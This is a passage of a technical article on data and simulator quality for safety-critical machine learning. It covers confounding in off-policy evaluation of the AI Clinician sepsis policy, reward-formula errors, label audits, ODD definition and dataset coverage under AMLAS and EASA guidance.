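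The researchers divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions into four-hour periods. An algorithm sorted the patient's condition in each period into one of 750 states, and the doses into one of 25 combinations. They then estimated how often patients in each state moved to each of the other states after each combination. These estimates served as a simulated patient, and another algorithm computed the policy with the highest expected reward in the simulation. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

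The researchers built 500 versions, selected one by its estimated value on held-out patients and evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. Its median estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Testing on other hospitals' data works well for detecting patterns peculiar to one hospital but poorly for detecting confounding, because doctors everywhere treat sicker patients more aggressively.

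Nobody had treated a patient according to the policy. The values came from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. The usual technique, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. If the policy recommends exactly one dose in each period, a patient counts only if the doctors gave the recommended dose every time. If doctors agree with the policy 70 percent of the time, the chance that they agree throughout 13 periods is 0.7¹³, or about 1 percent.

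In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues examined this problem with a similar learner and records from the same database. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients contributed to the estimate, and their stays averaged 3.7 periods instead of the usual 13. One estimator rated a policy of never treating anyone highest, because the only patients who counted were those well enough to need neither drug.

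The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on similar patients left untreated, so it rated minimal treatment, which doctors rarely or never chose, above treatments with known poor results. In the dosing example, by contrast, every combination of severity and dose had at least 20 patients. Recording severity would solve the problem there, but it would not supply outcomes for treatments that nobody gave.

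Another common argument for such policies is that patients die least often when their doctors happen to give the recommended dose. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, and patients whose doses are closest to zero die least often because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients.

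### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They re-created the method with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. They argued that importance sampling leaves out the difficult cases where the policy and the doctors disagree, and that a reward based only on long-term survival hides the link between the drugs and blood pressure.

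The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the critics had used a different model and a narrower group of patients, and had drawn conclusions from one hand-picked case. They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflected only the healthiest patients. But they denied that their own policy had benefited in the same way, since on average it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also defended the reward, citing evidence that treatments aimed at short-term measurements such as blood pressure can worsen survival.

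The objections to the re-creation are fair, and one patient proves little about a different model. The reply on vasopressors is less convincing. It shows that the policy was not simply avoiding treatment, but an average dose does not show whether the sickest patients would get the right dose. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that they had restricted the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. But in 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, 5 percent or fewer of the patients had received the recommended treatment.

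Both sides agreed that the policy was not ready for patients, and the developers described it as a proof of concept. Follow-up work has moved into hospitals, but apparently not yet to a trial of whether patients benefit. The protocol for Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study in four intensive-care units to confirm that the software runs reliably. A later pilot, listed with 64 participants in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, asks doctors about the suggested doses, including whether they would intervene if a dose were about to be given automatically (MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*). Their answers could reveal obviously dangerous advice, but not whether unusual advice that seems reasonable would save lives.

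Running the policy in a simulator can show how large the error might be. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag hid glucose levels and diabetes status from a learner in a simple sepsis simulator. Off-policy evaluation gave an optimistic estimate of the resulting policy, which performed poorly when they ran it.

### Checks for unrecorded reasons

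The first check is to ask the people who acted what they were responding to, then look for each of those things in the data. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder, so this check has to rely on people who know the work. In the pneumonia case, a nurse could have said where asthmatic patients were sent. In a power plant, if an operator slows a pump because it sounds wrong, the log will show pumps failing after being slowed, and a model trained on it may learn that slowing a pump is harmful.

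If the reason is in the records, analysts can compare outcomes within strata (groups of cases alike in that respect). In the dosing example, separating severe from mild patients reverses the conclusion. But the comparison depends on how accurately the records show severity. Suppose they give the wrong severity for one patient in five, regardless of dose and outcome. Among patients recorded as severe, the death rate is then 37.9 percent on the high dose and 35.0 percent on the low dose. Among those recorded as mild, it is 22.5 and 12.9 percent. The high dose looks worse in both groups, although it is actually better. With one error in ten, it still looks worse in the group recorded as mild.

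Learned summaries of a patient's condition can lose information about severity in the same way. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and trained a policy, then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The recommendations matched those of the first run just 26 percent of the time. A developer can easily repeat this test, and agreement this low shows that the advice depends heavily on an arbitrary grouping.

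When the reason can't be recovered, analysts can ask how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) develops a worst-case check of this kind for series of decisions. Analysts can do the check by hand for a single decision. Suppose an unrecorded factor could at most double the odds of receiving the high dose. Then the odds of death on a given dose can differ by at most a factor of two between the patients who received it and those who did not.

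In the dosing example, if severity had a twofold influence on the odds of getting the high dose, between 15.6 and 26.7 percent of patients could die if everyone got the low dose, and between 26.4 and 41.3 percent if everyone got the high dose. These ranges overlap slightly, so even a twofold influence leaves some doubt about which dose leads to fewer deaths. The real influence of severity was sixteenfold, since the odds of getting the high dose were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones.

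### Errors in rewards and simulators

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, even when that reward comes from an error in the reward formula or the simulator. A better optimiser finds such errors more reliably. Suppose a simulator is built from patient records, and for one kind of patient the usual treatment has 500 recorded cases and 80 percent survival. Five unusual treatments have two cases each, and their true survival rate is 60 percent. The chance that both patients on a given unusual treatment survived is 36 percent, so the chance that this happened for at least one of the five is 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89 percent. If so, the simulator will show 100 percent survival for an inferior treatment, and the policy will select it.

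Gottesman and colleagues documented a result that may have arisen partly in this way. Their reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, and it shrank by 5 percent for every four-hour period before the end of the stay. Such discounting is common in reinforcement learning. For a death rate *m* and an average stay of *T* periods, a policy's value is roughly

0.95ᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2*m*)

With the actual death rate of 21 percent and an average stay of 13 periods, the doctors' policy is worth about 30. If nobody died, it would be worth about 51. The learned policy's value on the simulated patient was 70. To reach 70, it would have to save every patient and cut the average stay to about seven periods (the paper's figure is fewer than six). Its high value is therefore much better evidence of a fault in the simulator than of excellent treatment.

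The formula also shows a problem with the reward. A policy under which 15 percent of patients die and the average stay is six periods receives the same reward as one under which every patient survives and the average stay is 13 periods. No doctor would accept that trade-off, and presumably nobody intended it. Gottesman and colleagues do not report that their policy exploited it.

Limiting the actions a policy can take can also cause problems. When the researchers let a policy decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

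*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) recommends holding a simulator to the same standards as training data. The simulator should reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply the inputs that the deployed system will receive. The paper's method leaves reward design to a later stage of the assurance process.

Reproducing known outcomes is a weak check on a simulator, because a simulator can match them under the old policy and still be wrong about a new one. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that 22.47 percent of their simulated patients died under the doctors' policy, compared with 22.5 percent of the real ones. In the dosing example, a simulator without severity would predict 33 percent deaths on the high dose and 20 percent on the low dose. Since the doctors used the two doses equally often,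 it would predict 26.5 percent deaths overall, which is exactly right, but it would still recommend the wrong dose.

Inspecting the episodes with the highest reward is more useful. A developer can first calculate the best score that is physically possible and treat anything higher as a fault, which would have caught the value of 70. Someone who knows the task should then check how the policy earned its reward in the best-scoring episodes. A few such episodes would have been enough to show that the driving comfort score favoured stationary cars. The developer should decide in advance which episodes to inspect, and include some chosen at random and some where the policy departs most from human practice. This avoids the complaint, which the AI Clinician's developers made against their critics, that the cases were hand-picked.

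### Labels that are wrong or misleading

In supervised learning, wrong labels have a similar effect to a wrong reward. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them working on automotive and other safety-critical AI. One engineer described laser-scanner data in which annotators had put lane markings in the wrong place. Automated checks could not detect the mistake, and there were too many markings to inspect by hand. The team therefore trained a model on all the labels, looked for recordings where its predictions differed greatly from the labels, and had those recordings relabelled.

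Checking labels against the model's predictions works well for isolated mistakes, because the model has learned from many correct examples. But if annotators misplace the marking in the same way at every junction, the model will learn to misplace it too, and the check will miss the error. Gopinath and colleagues call the method circular for this reason.

An audit therefore also needs a random sample of labels, checked by someone who did not produce them and preferably against a separate measurement. If 300 randomly chosen labels contain no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 1 percent (at a rate of 1 percent, a sample of that size would be free of errors only about 5 percent of the time). The sample could still miss a fault that occurs only at junctions, so the auditor should also sample each important type of scene separately.

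A label can also accurately record what happened and still be a bad example. One of the practitioners noted that teams have to judge whether recorded human driving was good enough to learn from. If a driver habitually cuts corners, a policy cloned from that driving is trained to do the same unless someone removes those examples.

Other errors come from how people store measurements. In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded values between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult. A simple plot of the values shows this gap.

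Combining measurements from a period into one summary can also hide which event came first. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within four hours. The summary for that period may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so a model trained on it could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. An auditor can find such cases by comparing some of the summaries with the original time-stamped records.

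### Events that leave no record

Some of the most important data never reach the dataset. A product owner who analyses vehicle fleet data told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording hardware. A team might study 10,000 crashes and believe it understands them while missing the worst 10 percent, which account for 95 percent of fatal accidents.

These figures come from one practitioner and are probably rough. If they are right, the recorded crashes make up 90 percent of all crashes but include only 5 percent of the fatal ones. An analyst who calculated the fatality rate from the recorded crashes alone would underestimate it by a factor of 18.

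Under-sampling is easier to correct when every kind of event has some chance of being recorded. If a recorder captures one severe crash in ten, the analyst can count each recorded crash ten times or wait until there are enough records. Neither method works if severe crashes always destroy the recorder, because there are no records to count and a larger fleet won't produce any. A controller trained on the remaining records may treat the most severe crash in them as the worst that can happen.

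Ethical limits, like physical ones, can make data impossible to collect. Doctors will not leave severely ill patients untreated to find out what happens, so the sepsis learners had no evidence against withholding treatment. Similarly, when an emergency shutdown system acts in an industrial plant, operators cannot record what would have happened without the shutdown.

Engineers can't see such a gap in the dataset itself, so they should start by listing the events that could destroy, disconnect or switch off each recorder, and the situations that people or safety systems always prevent. They can then compare the number of these cases in the dataset with an independent count. For road crashes, police and hospital records would show how many severe cases occurred, even if they contain none of the sensor data a controller needs.

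## Writing data requirements and checking a dataset against them

Data requirements state in writing what a dataset must contain. Without them, a gap such as the absence of severe crashes can easily go unnoticed. One established procedure for producing them is AMLAS, developed at the University of York and described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes similar steps in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which is not yet binding.

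Both procedures start from possible harm, not from the available data. Developers analyse the hazards, set safety requirements for the learned component, define the operational design domain (ODD), write data requirements and build the dataset, and then someone else checks it. They usually repeat these steps, because a failed check can show that an earlier document was wrong.

### From hazards to data requirements

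*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object in the car's path, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. The hazard analysis found that the network can cause harm in two ways, by missing a pedestrian or by making the car brake for something else ("ghost braking"). Missing a pedestrian is the more severe error, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver can do nothing about ghost braking.

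The developers derived numerical requirements from these hazards. The network must recognise 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. False positives must not exceed 0.1 percent per image.

Requirements like these need to be checked against each other. If a network missed 7 percent of pedestrian images at random, about 4 percent of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The network would meet the accuracy requirement but fail the sequence requirement, which allows only 1 percent. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on a single measure, partly because some errors are more harmful than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

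The ODD defines the conditions under which these requirements apply. SMIRK's ODD covers a rural single-lane road on a clear day with the sun overhead, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers kept it this small so that they could complete a whole safety case.

A real ODD needs more structure. EASA separates the operating domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned component, which is usually narrower. For example, an aircraft may fly in fog while its camera-based component works only in clear air. The component's ODD also needs parameters that a pilot would not normally mention, such as image brightness and the blur caused by vibration. The permitted range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. A table that lists each range separately would allow top speed in heavy rain, even if the designers never intended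 that combination.

Data requirements carry all this over to the dataset. AMLAS groups them under four properties, shown here with examples from SMIRK.

| Property | What the developers specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the place and equipment of use | Every image shows the road from a camera position like the car's own |
| Completeness | Which operating conditions must appear | Crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
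| Accuracy | How close labels and measurements must be to the truth | The box around a pedestrian contains the whole person and is at most 10 percent too large in any dimension |
| Balance | In what proportions classes and features must appear | Enough examples of each sex and age group for fair treatment |

Specific data requirements are easier to check than vague ones. It is easy to show that a dataset has no pedestrian at 90 metres, but hard to show that its range of conditions is insufficient. SMIRK's developers adapted an older set of requirements that asked for a "sufficient" range of conditions, and they removed that word to make the requirements more specific. They also drew up a matrix linking each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports, which restores some of the traceability that engineers lose when they replace code with a network.

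### What each document must contain

The documents below come from AMLAS. The last column gives the closest objective in EASA's paper, which uses the code DA for requirements and DM for data management.

| Document | Contents | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the learned component | Measurable performance and robustness requirements, each tied to a hazard | DA-02 |
| Operating environment | Parameters of the ODD, their ranges and how they depend on each other | DA-03 |
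| Data requirements | The four properties, plus all assumptions about the environment | DA-04 |
| Justification report | Reasons why data of this kind would make it possible to train a network that meets its safety requirements | DA-07 |
| Data generation log | Decisions made in collecting, cleaning, labelling and adding data | DM-01 to DM-05 |
| Three datasets | Development, internal test and verification data | DM-06 |
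| Validation results | A check of each dataset against the requirements, with a reason for accepting each gap | DM-07, DM-08 |

EASA is stricter than AMLAS in some respects. Developers must be able to trace each data point to its origin and reproduce every operation on it. They must also report derived requirements, which arise during the work rather than from a higher-level document. For example, if developers discover that the network needs a minimum image brightness, they must tell the people responsible for the safety assessment, because the aircraft or car now needs some other protection in the dark.

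The justification report depends on people reading carefully. SMIRK's developers used a formal inspection in which reviewers from several organisations examined the documents separately, then met two weeks later to pool their findings. The inspection added two missing requirements: the network must recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

When reviewers read separately, the team can also use a technique called capture-recapture to estimate how many faults nobody has found. If one reviewer finds ten faults, another finds eight, and five are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 5 = 16. Together they have found 13, so about three remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of fault, which is likely when they share a profession.

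### Keeping the check independent

AMLAS reserves the verification data for a separate team and hides them from the developers. Otherwise a developer who sees a failing image can find a network that passes on that image without repairing the general fault. (EASA calls the corresponding set the test set, and uses "validation set" for data that developers use during training.)

For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart count as different data points, even though they are almost the same picture. Splitting the data by whole recordings still leaves the same coincidences in the training and test sets if one fleet made all the recordings. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* asks developers to show that performance does not fall much between training and test data,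 but a network that relies on one of these coincidences can pass that comparison because the coincidence holds in both sets.

SMIRK's developers made a stricter split by assigning each pedestrian figure to only one set, so the child, the construction worker and the businesswoman appear only in the verification data. This tests whether the network generalizes beyond the three figures it was trained on. But the training data then contain no children, although the completeness requirements require every type of pedestrian in the ODD. A project should therefore state whether each requirement applies to every dataset, as EASA wants for completeness, or to the datasets combined.

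Simply comparing documents can reveal a gap in the data before any training. SMIRK's requirements call for pedestrians at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. The data came from a systematic grid of 616 scenarios for each of eight figures, or 4,928 in all, in which pedestrians move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second. None of them stands still, although the same paper describes standing pedestrians as difficult for some detection systems. AMLAS allows such a discrepancy if the developers explain why it is acceptable, which they can do only if they have noticed it.

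### Counting combinations

Suppose the developers of an emergency-braking controller name six factors that affect recognition: light, weather, type of road user, direction of movement, how much of the person is hidden, and the car's speed. If each factor has four values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The dataset should contain some data for each combination, and EASA suggests counting the data points in each as one way to assess completeness. The developers must first divide continuous factors such as speed into bands, and they should justify their choice of bands because the count does not distinguish between values within a band.

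With ten such factors, the grid has over a million combinations. Hawkins and colleagues give a road-sign example with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that the data for most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and ask developers to list the missing ones and explain why the system is safe without them.

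Pairwise coverage is a less demanding target from conventional software testing. It requires every pair of values from two different factors to occur together at least once. Six factors with four values each form 15 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, for a total of 240 pairs of values. One scenario contains 15 of these, so at least 16 scenarios are needed, and in practice about 20 well-chosen ones are enough.

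Those 20 scenarios would reveal that a network always misses cyclists in fog, because at least one of them has a cyclist in fog. They could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a half-hidden child at dusk, because they can contain at most 400 of the 1,280 combinations of three values.

The same 20 scenarios would be dangerous as a training set. Light and weather have 16 combinations, and at least 12 of them would occur only once. When a combination occurs only once, it determines everything else in the scene, including who is on the road. A set designed to cover every pair with the fewest scenarios therefore contains the kind of coincidences that produce shortcuts.

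Adding the right action as a seventh factor helps to find shortcuts. With two values, "brake" and "do not brake", it adds 48 pairs. If every snowy scene in the dataset calls for braking, the count will show that the pair "snow, do not brake" is missing. However, a single example would be enough for the pair to count as covered, and the merged robot datasets showed that a few exceptions can leave a shortcut almost intact. The requirement should therefore set a minimum share for each pair.

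### Rare conditions

Random collection misses rare combinations of conditions more often than people expect. If 2 percent of encounters happen on unlit roads at night and 0.5 percent involve a wheelchair user, and the two are independent, both occur together in one of every 10,000 encounters on average. A random set of 20,000 encounters would contain two such cases on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 percent.

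If a condition occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a dataset needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once, and about 157,000 for the same chance of including it at least ten times. If the requirements name ten separate conditions this rare, a dataset of 30,000 encounters has roughly a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. These figures assume that the samples are independent, so developers should count encounters rather than video frames. At ten frames per second, 30,000 frames cover 50 minutes of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather.

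Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Seeking out or staging rare conditions fills the gaps that random collection leaves, but it makes those conditions more common in the dataset than in operation. If nearly all the night images in a training set contain a pedestrian, the network may learn to brake when it detects only shadows.

Test data involve the same conflict between matching operating conditions and including enough rare cases. Suppose a controller recognises 99 percent of pedestrians on lit roads and 80 percent on unlit ones. If 2 percent of encounters are on unlit roads, its overall rate in operation is 98.6 percent. A representative test of 1,000 encounters would measure that rate well but include only about 20 unlit ones, too few to tell 80 percent from 90. A test with 500 of each would measure the unlit rate much better, but its raw overall score would be 89.5 percent.

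Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that test data must follow the proportions found in operation. In his example, two competent testers measure the same image classifier's accuracy at 94 and 86 percent because one used mostly cats and the other mostly dogs. With the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany, the figure is 90.7 percent. AMLAS, by contrast, calls for verification data that concentrate on challenging conditions.

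The two positions are compatible if the developers report results by group and weight each group by its share in operation. The test with 500 of each then gives 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 80, which is again 98.6 percent. Separate training and test sets help because each can have its own mix. The training set can contain extra rare cases, while the test data can have one part drawn at random, for the overall rate, and another chosen to cover difficult conditions. Since EASA expects every set to be both complete and representative, developers should record how much they enriched each group, so that a reviewer can restore the true proportions.

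*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines target distributions for the operating parameters and compares the simulated dataset with them to find underrepresented regions. Only then does it assess completeness. The result supports EASA's objective DM-08, a final confirmation that the test data cover the whole ODD.

### When the data come from a simulator

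Requirements for simulated data should cover the simulator as well as its output. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to record the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the data collection. They also ask developers to identify where the simulator differs from the real world and show that the differences do not affect safety. The simulator may need its own approval, much as aviation engineers must qualify some software tools. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added for conditions such as the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. It makes an exception for a network that replaces a detailed physical model, since that model can supply all the test data.

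In reinforcement learning there may be no fixed dataset to inspect. AMLAS-RL, the 2025 adaptation by Imrie and colleagues, therefore replaces the three datasets with three plans:

- The training plan states which simulator the developers will use, how each episode starts and ends, how the policy receives its inputs and carries out its actions, and what the developers will record.
- The internal test plan states how they will compare candidate policies with the safety requirements.
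- The verification plan comes from an independent team, which keeps it from the developers and looks for conditions in which the policy fails.

Completeness thus becomes a requirement on the range of starting conditions and on what the simulator can represent, while balance requires the policy to explore widely and revisit situations where appropriate.

The paper's example is a small simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10 percent of missions. The developers placed everything at random and ran 1,000 trials. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.2 percent, spent 15.9 steps in unsafe zones on average and collided in 7.6 percent, so they passed it to the verification team, which obtained similar results in 500 random trials. The team then ran 250 trials that started close to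 the obstacle. In these, the vehicle reached its goal in 57.6 percent and spent 23.5 steps in unsafe zones on average.

The fall in the success rate is small enough to be due to chance in 250 trials. The longer time in unsafe zones is the stronger finding, and random placement had hidden it. Even the random trials did not really establish that the system met the requirement on this time. The requirement forbids any mission from exceeding 20 steps, and an average of 15.9 gives little evidence of whether individual missions did.

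An error in the paper also illustrates why people must validate requirements. The printed formal version of the requirements swaps the codes for arrival and collision, so it requires a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results suggest that this is only a misprint, but a controller optimised for the formula as printed would collide at least that often.

### What EASA's research project found

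Counting boxes works for a handful of named factors but works badly for images because, as EASA notes, nobody can codify all the possible backgrounds. The agency therefore commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project examined three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage in pictures of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

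EASA's paper describes four kinds of method from the project's interim report. Principal component analysis finds the two or three directions in which the data vary most and plots the data along them. Clusters in the plot suggest oversampling, and empty areas suggest missing conditions. A graph-based method follows combinations of features through the dataset like the branches of a tree and shows where most of the data lie. Entropy-based analysis measures how complex the samples are and can reveal regions so varied that the dataset probably contains too few examples of them. Similarity analysis compares two datasets, such as the training and test sets, sample by sample.

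These methods establish less than their users might hope. A plot that reduces six factors to two dimensions can look full even when many combinations of three values are missing, because other points cover the gaps. An evenly filled plot also does not show whether the proportions in the dataset match those in operation.

The project's final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), reached a similar view after broader tests. The researchers reviewed more than 80 sources, identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then larger ones, and finally the aviation cases. They obtained usable results for tables and images but not for their numerical representations of speech. No method isolated even some of the factors, mostly because the methods were designed for other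 purposes. Experts had to interpret the results of every method carefully, and no method was adequate alone.

The MLEAP Consortium still dismissed few of the methods, and recommends combining them, guided by the ODD and the trained network's failures. Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect before training, then use the network's failures to find what they overlooked. If it fails more often in bright sunlight, for example, they can collect more images in those conditions. They must look for such failures with the internal test data, because verification data used this way would no longer be valid for the final check.

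### Deriving the domain from data, and adding probabilities

All of this assumes that experts can write the ODD. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) say that the ranges of some parameters are fairly evident, but that the connections between parameters can be almost impossible to define beforehand, especially where weather is involved. They propose deriving the ODD from data recorded during operation.

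In their method, each recorded condition has a bell-shaped influence, αᵢ, which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of any new condition *x* combines the influences of all the recordings:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × …

If two recordings each contribute 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold so that only a chosen share of known valid conditions falls outside. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the procedure shrinks the bell curves that contribute most to its score. The resulting region can have any shape, so it can represent a rule such as a safe landing speed that depends on visibility.

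The method is well suited to finding dependencies that experts overlooked, and a run-time monitor could use the same score. But if developers derive the ODD from the dataset they intend to check for completeness, the dataset will cover it almost by construction, and a condition that nobody recorded will be missing from both. The check is useful only if the ODD comes from other recordings or if experts compare it with their own list. The method also does not measure representativeness, because it merges near-duplicate records and ignores how often each occurred when it draws the boundary.

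Wiesbrock addresses the proportions by attaching probabilities to an ODD that experts have divided into classes. For the six-factor braking example, a complete description would need 4,095 probabilities. He asks instead for the frequency of each value by itself, which takes 18 numbers, plus simple functions that describe how the factors depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities. Testers can draw scenarios from the resulting distribution and calculate how many they need for a given accuracy target.

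The dependencies are the weak point. Suppose heavy rain and standing water each occur in 1 percent of cases. They coincide once in 10,000 cases if they are independent, but once in 100 if they always occur together. Wiesbrock would also like experts to keep subdividing each class until all its members are equally likely to cause a failure. He admits that this is hardly possible systematically, but argues that a rough model is still better than none. That is probably right for estimating an overall failure rate, but a rough model could be badly misleading for deciding which rare combinations to leave out.

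One remedy is to show the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) calculates representativeness as an interval, because developers know the true operating conditions only from limited data. The technique starts from a range of prior assumptions instead of one. In a common version, the analyst adds two imaginary observations to the data, each of which could either include the condition being measured or not. If 3 of 100 recorded trips included an unlit road, the estimated share of such trips is between 2.9 and 4.9 percent. With 30 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 3.0 and 3.2 percent.

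### Factors that nobody listed

The most serious objection to this procedure is that nobody can list in advance all the factors that matter. Coverage calculations apply only to the factors someone named. The robot that reached for the wrong object relied on the camera's viewpoint, which would not have been in a list of objects, positions and instructions. Hawkins and colleagues themselves describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they write down, and consider it very hard to produce even a credible set of requirements for an open environment. Deriving the ODD from data does not solve this problem, because someone still has to choose which parameters to record.

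Developers can reduce the problem by shrinking the ODD. With one road type, one kind of light and no other traffic, fewer unlisted factors can vary. However, the system can then be used in fewer places, and SMIRK's ODD would be too small for any real car. Developers can also require the system to reject unfamiliar input, as SMIRK's developers did. This can catch a condition that was absent from the training data, but not a familiar-looking scene in which a coincidence from that data no longer holds.

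Recordings can also show that a list is incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures that de Gelder and colleagues developed for testing automated vehicles. The first measures how much of the ODD the recordings cover, and the second measures how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario categories. If 4 percent of the driving fits no category, the catalogue is missing something that happens on the road. This works for events that people can recognise as different, but less well for subtle properties of an image.

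For images, EASA suggests a discriminator, a procedure that estimates whether a dataset comes from the intended distribution. It must give a high probability to data from inside the domain and a low probability to data outside it. Developers can test it on unlabeled images. It requires a trustworthy reference sample rather than a list of factors, but that sample may contain the same coincidences as the training data.

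The merged robot datasets suggest a precaution that takes little effort. Developers often don't know what distinguishes one data source from another, but they usually know which source each example came from. They can treat source, camera, site, date and annotator as factors and check that the correct actions occur in similar proportions across the values of each. If braking is equally common in the data from every site, a cue that merely identifies the site cannot help the network to predict braking. This check does not cover coincidences within a single site, which testers may find only by deliberately changing the scene.

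## Collecting, repairing and protecting the training data

Once developers know that a cue accompanies the right action only by coincidence, they can change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the action, or keep the policy from using the cue. The main methods require very different amounts of resources.

| Method | What the developers do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variation | Choose the camera, background and other irrelevant conditions separately from the task | Time to rearrange the scene between recordings |
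| Overlap | Record some of the same tasks under the conditions of every site | New demonstrations |
| Augmentation | Edit existing recordings so that the cue and the action no longer match | Computing, and checks that each recorded action is still right |
| Withholding | Remove the cue from the policy's input | Any useful information that goes with it |
| DAgger | Let the policy act, ask the expert what it should have done, and retrain | Expert time, and a safe place for the policy to make mistakes |
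| Search by intervention | Train a policy that can use any subset of its inputs, then test subsets | Trial runs or expert answers |

### Breaking the coincidence during collection

Varying factors independently does not necessarily require more demonstrations. In the two-bag experiment by Xing and colleagues, the robot saw one task only from the left camera and the other only from the right. The researchers could have tossed a coin to choose the camera for each of the 40 demonstrations. Each bag would then have had only about a 4 percent chance of getting 15 or more of its 20 demonstrations from the same camera. Alternating the cameras would have removed that risk.

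A laboratory can switch cameras much more easily than it can change its walls or its robot. Xing and colleagues recommend fixing such factors when they are inessential and systematically varying those the robot must cope with. They point out that the developers of two recent robot models, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the merged OXE collection and built controlled datasets of this kind. This is weak support for the recommendation, because those models differ from others in many ways. Fixing a factor also narrows the ODD, since training data from one camera position support using the policy only at that position.

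Adding overlapping examples can repair a dataset that already contains a coincidental correlation. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both cameras, to data in which each camera had recorded a different object. Success on the swapped combinations of object and camera rose from 20 to 75 percent, and the shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.

The new data did not completely remove the coincidence. Suppose there were 20 demonstrations of the third object from each camera, making 80 in all. The camera would then give half a bit of information about the object, down from one bit, because each bag was still recorded from only one camera. A policy could fit every example by following the instruction for the third object and using the camera to choose between the bags. The trained policy apparently did not learn this rule, perhaps because always following the instruction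 is simpler. The rule would not have fit the data if both bags had been recorded from both cameras.

### Editing existing recordings

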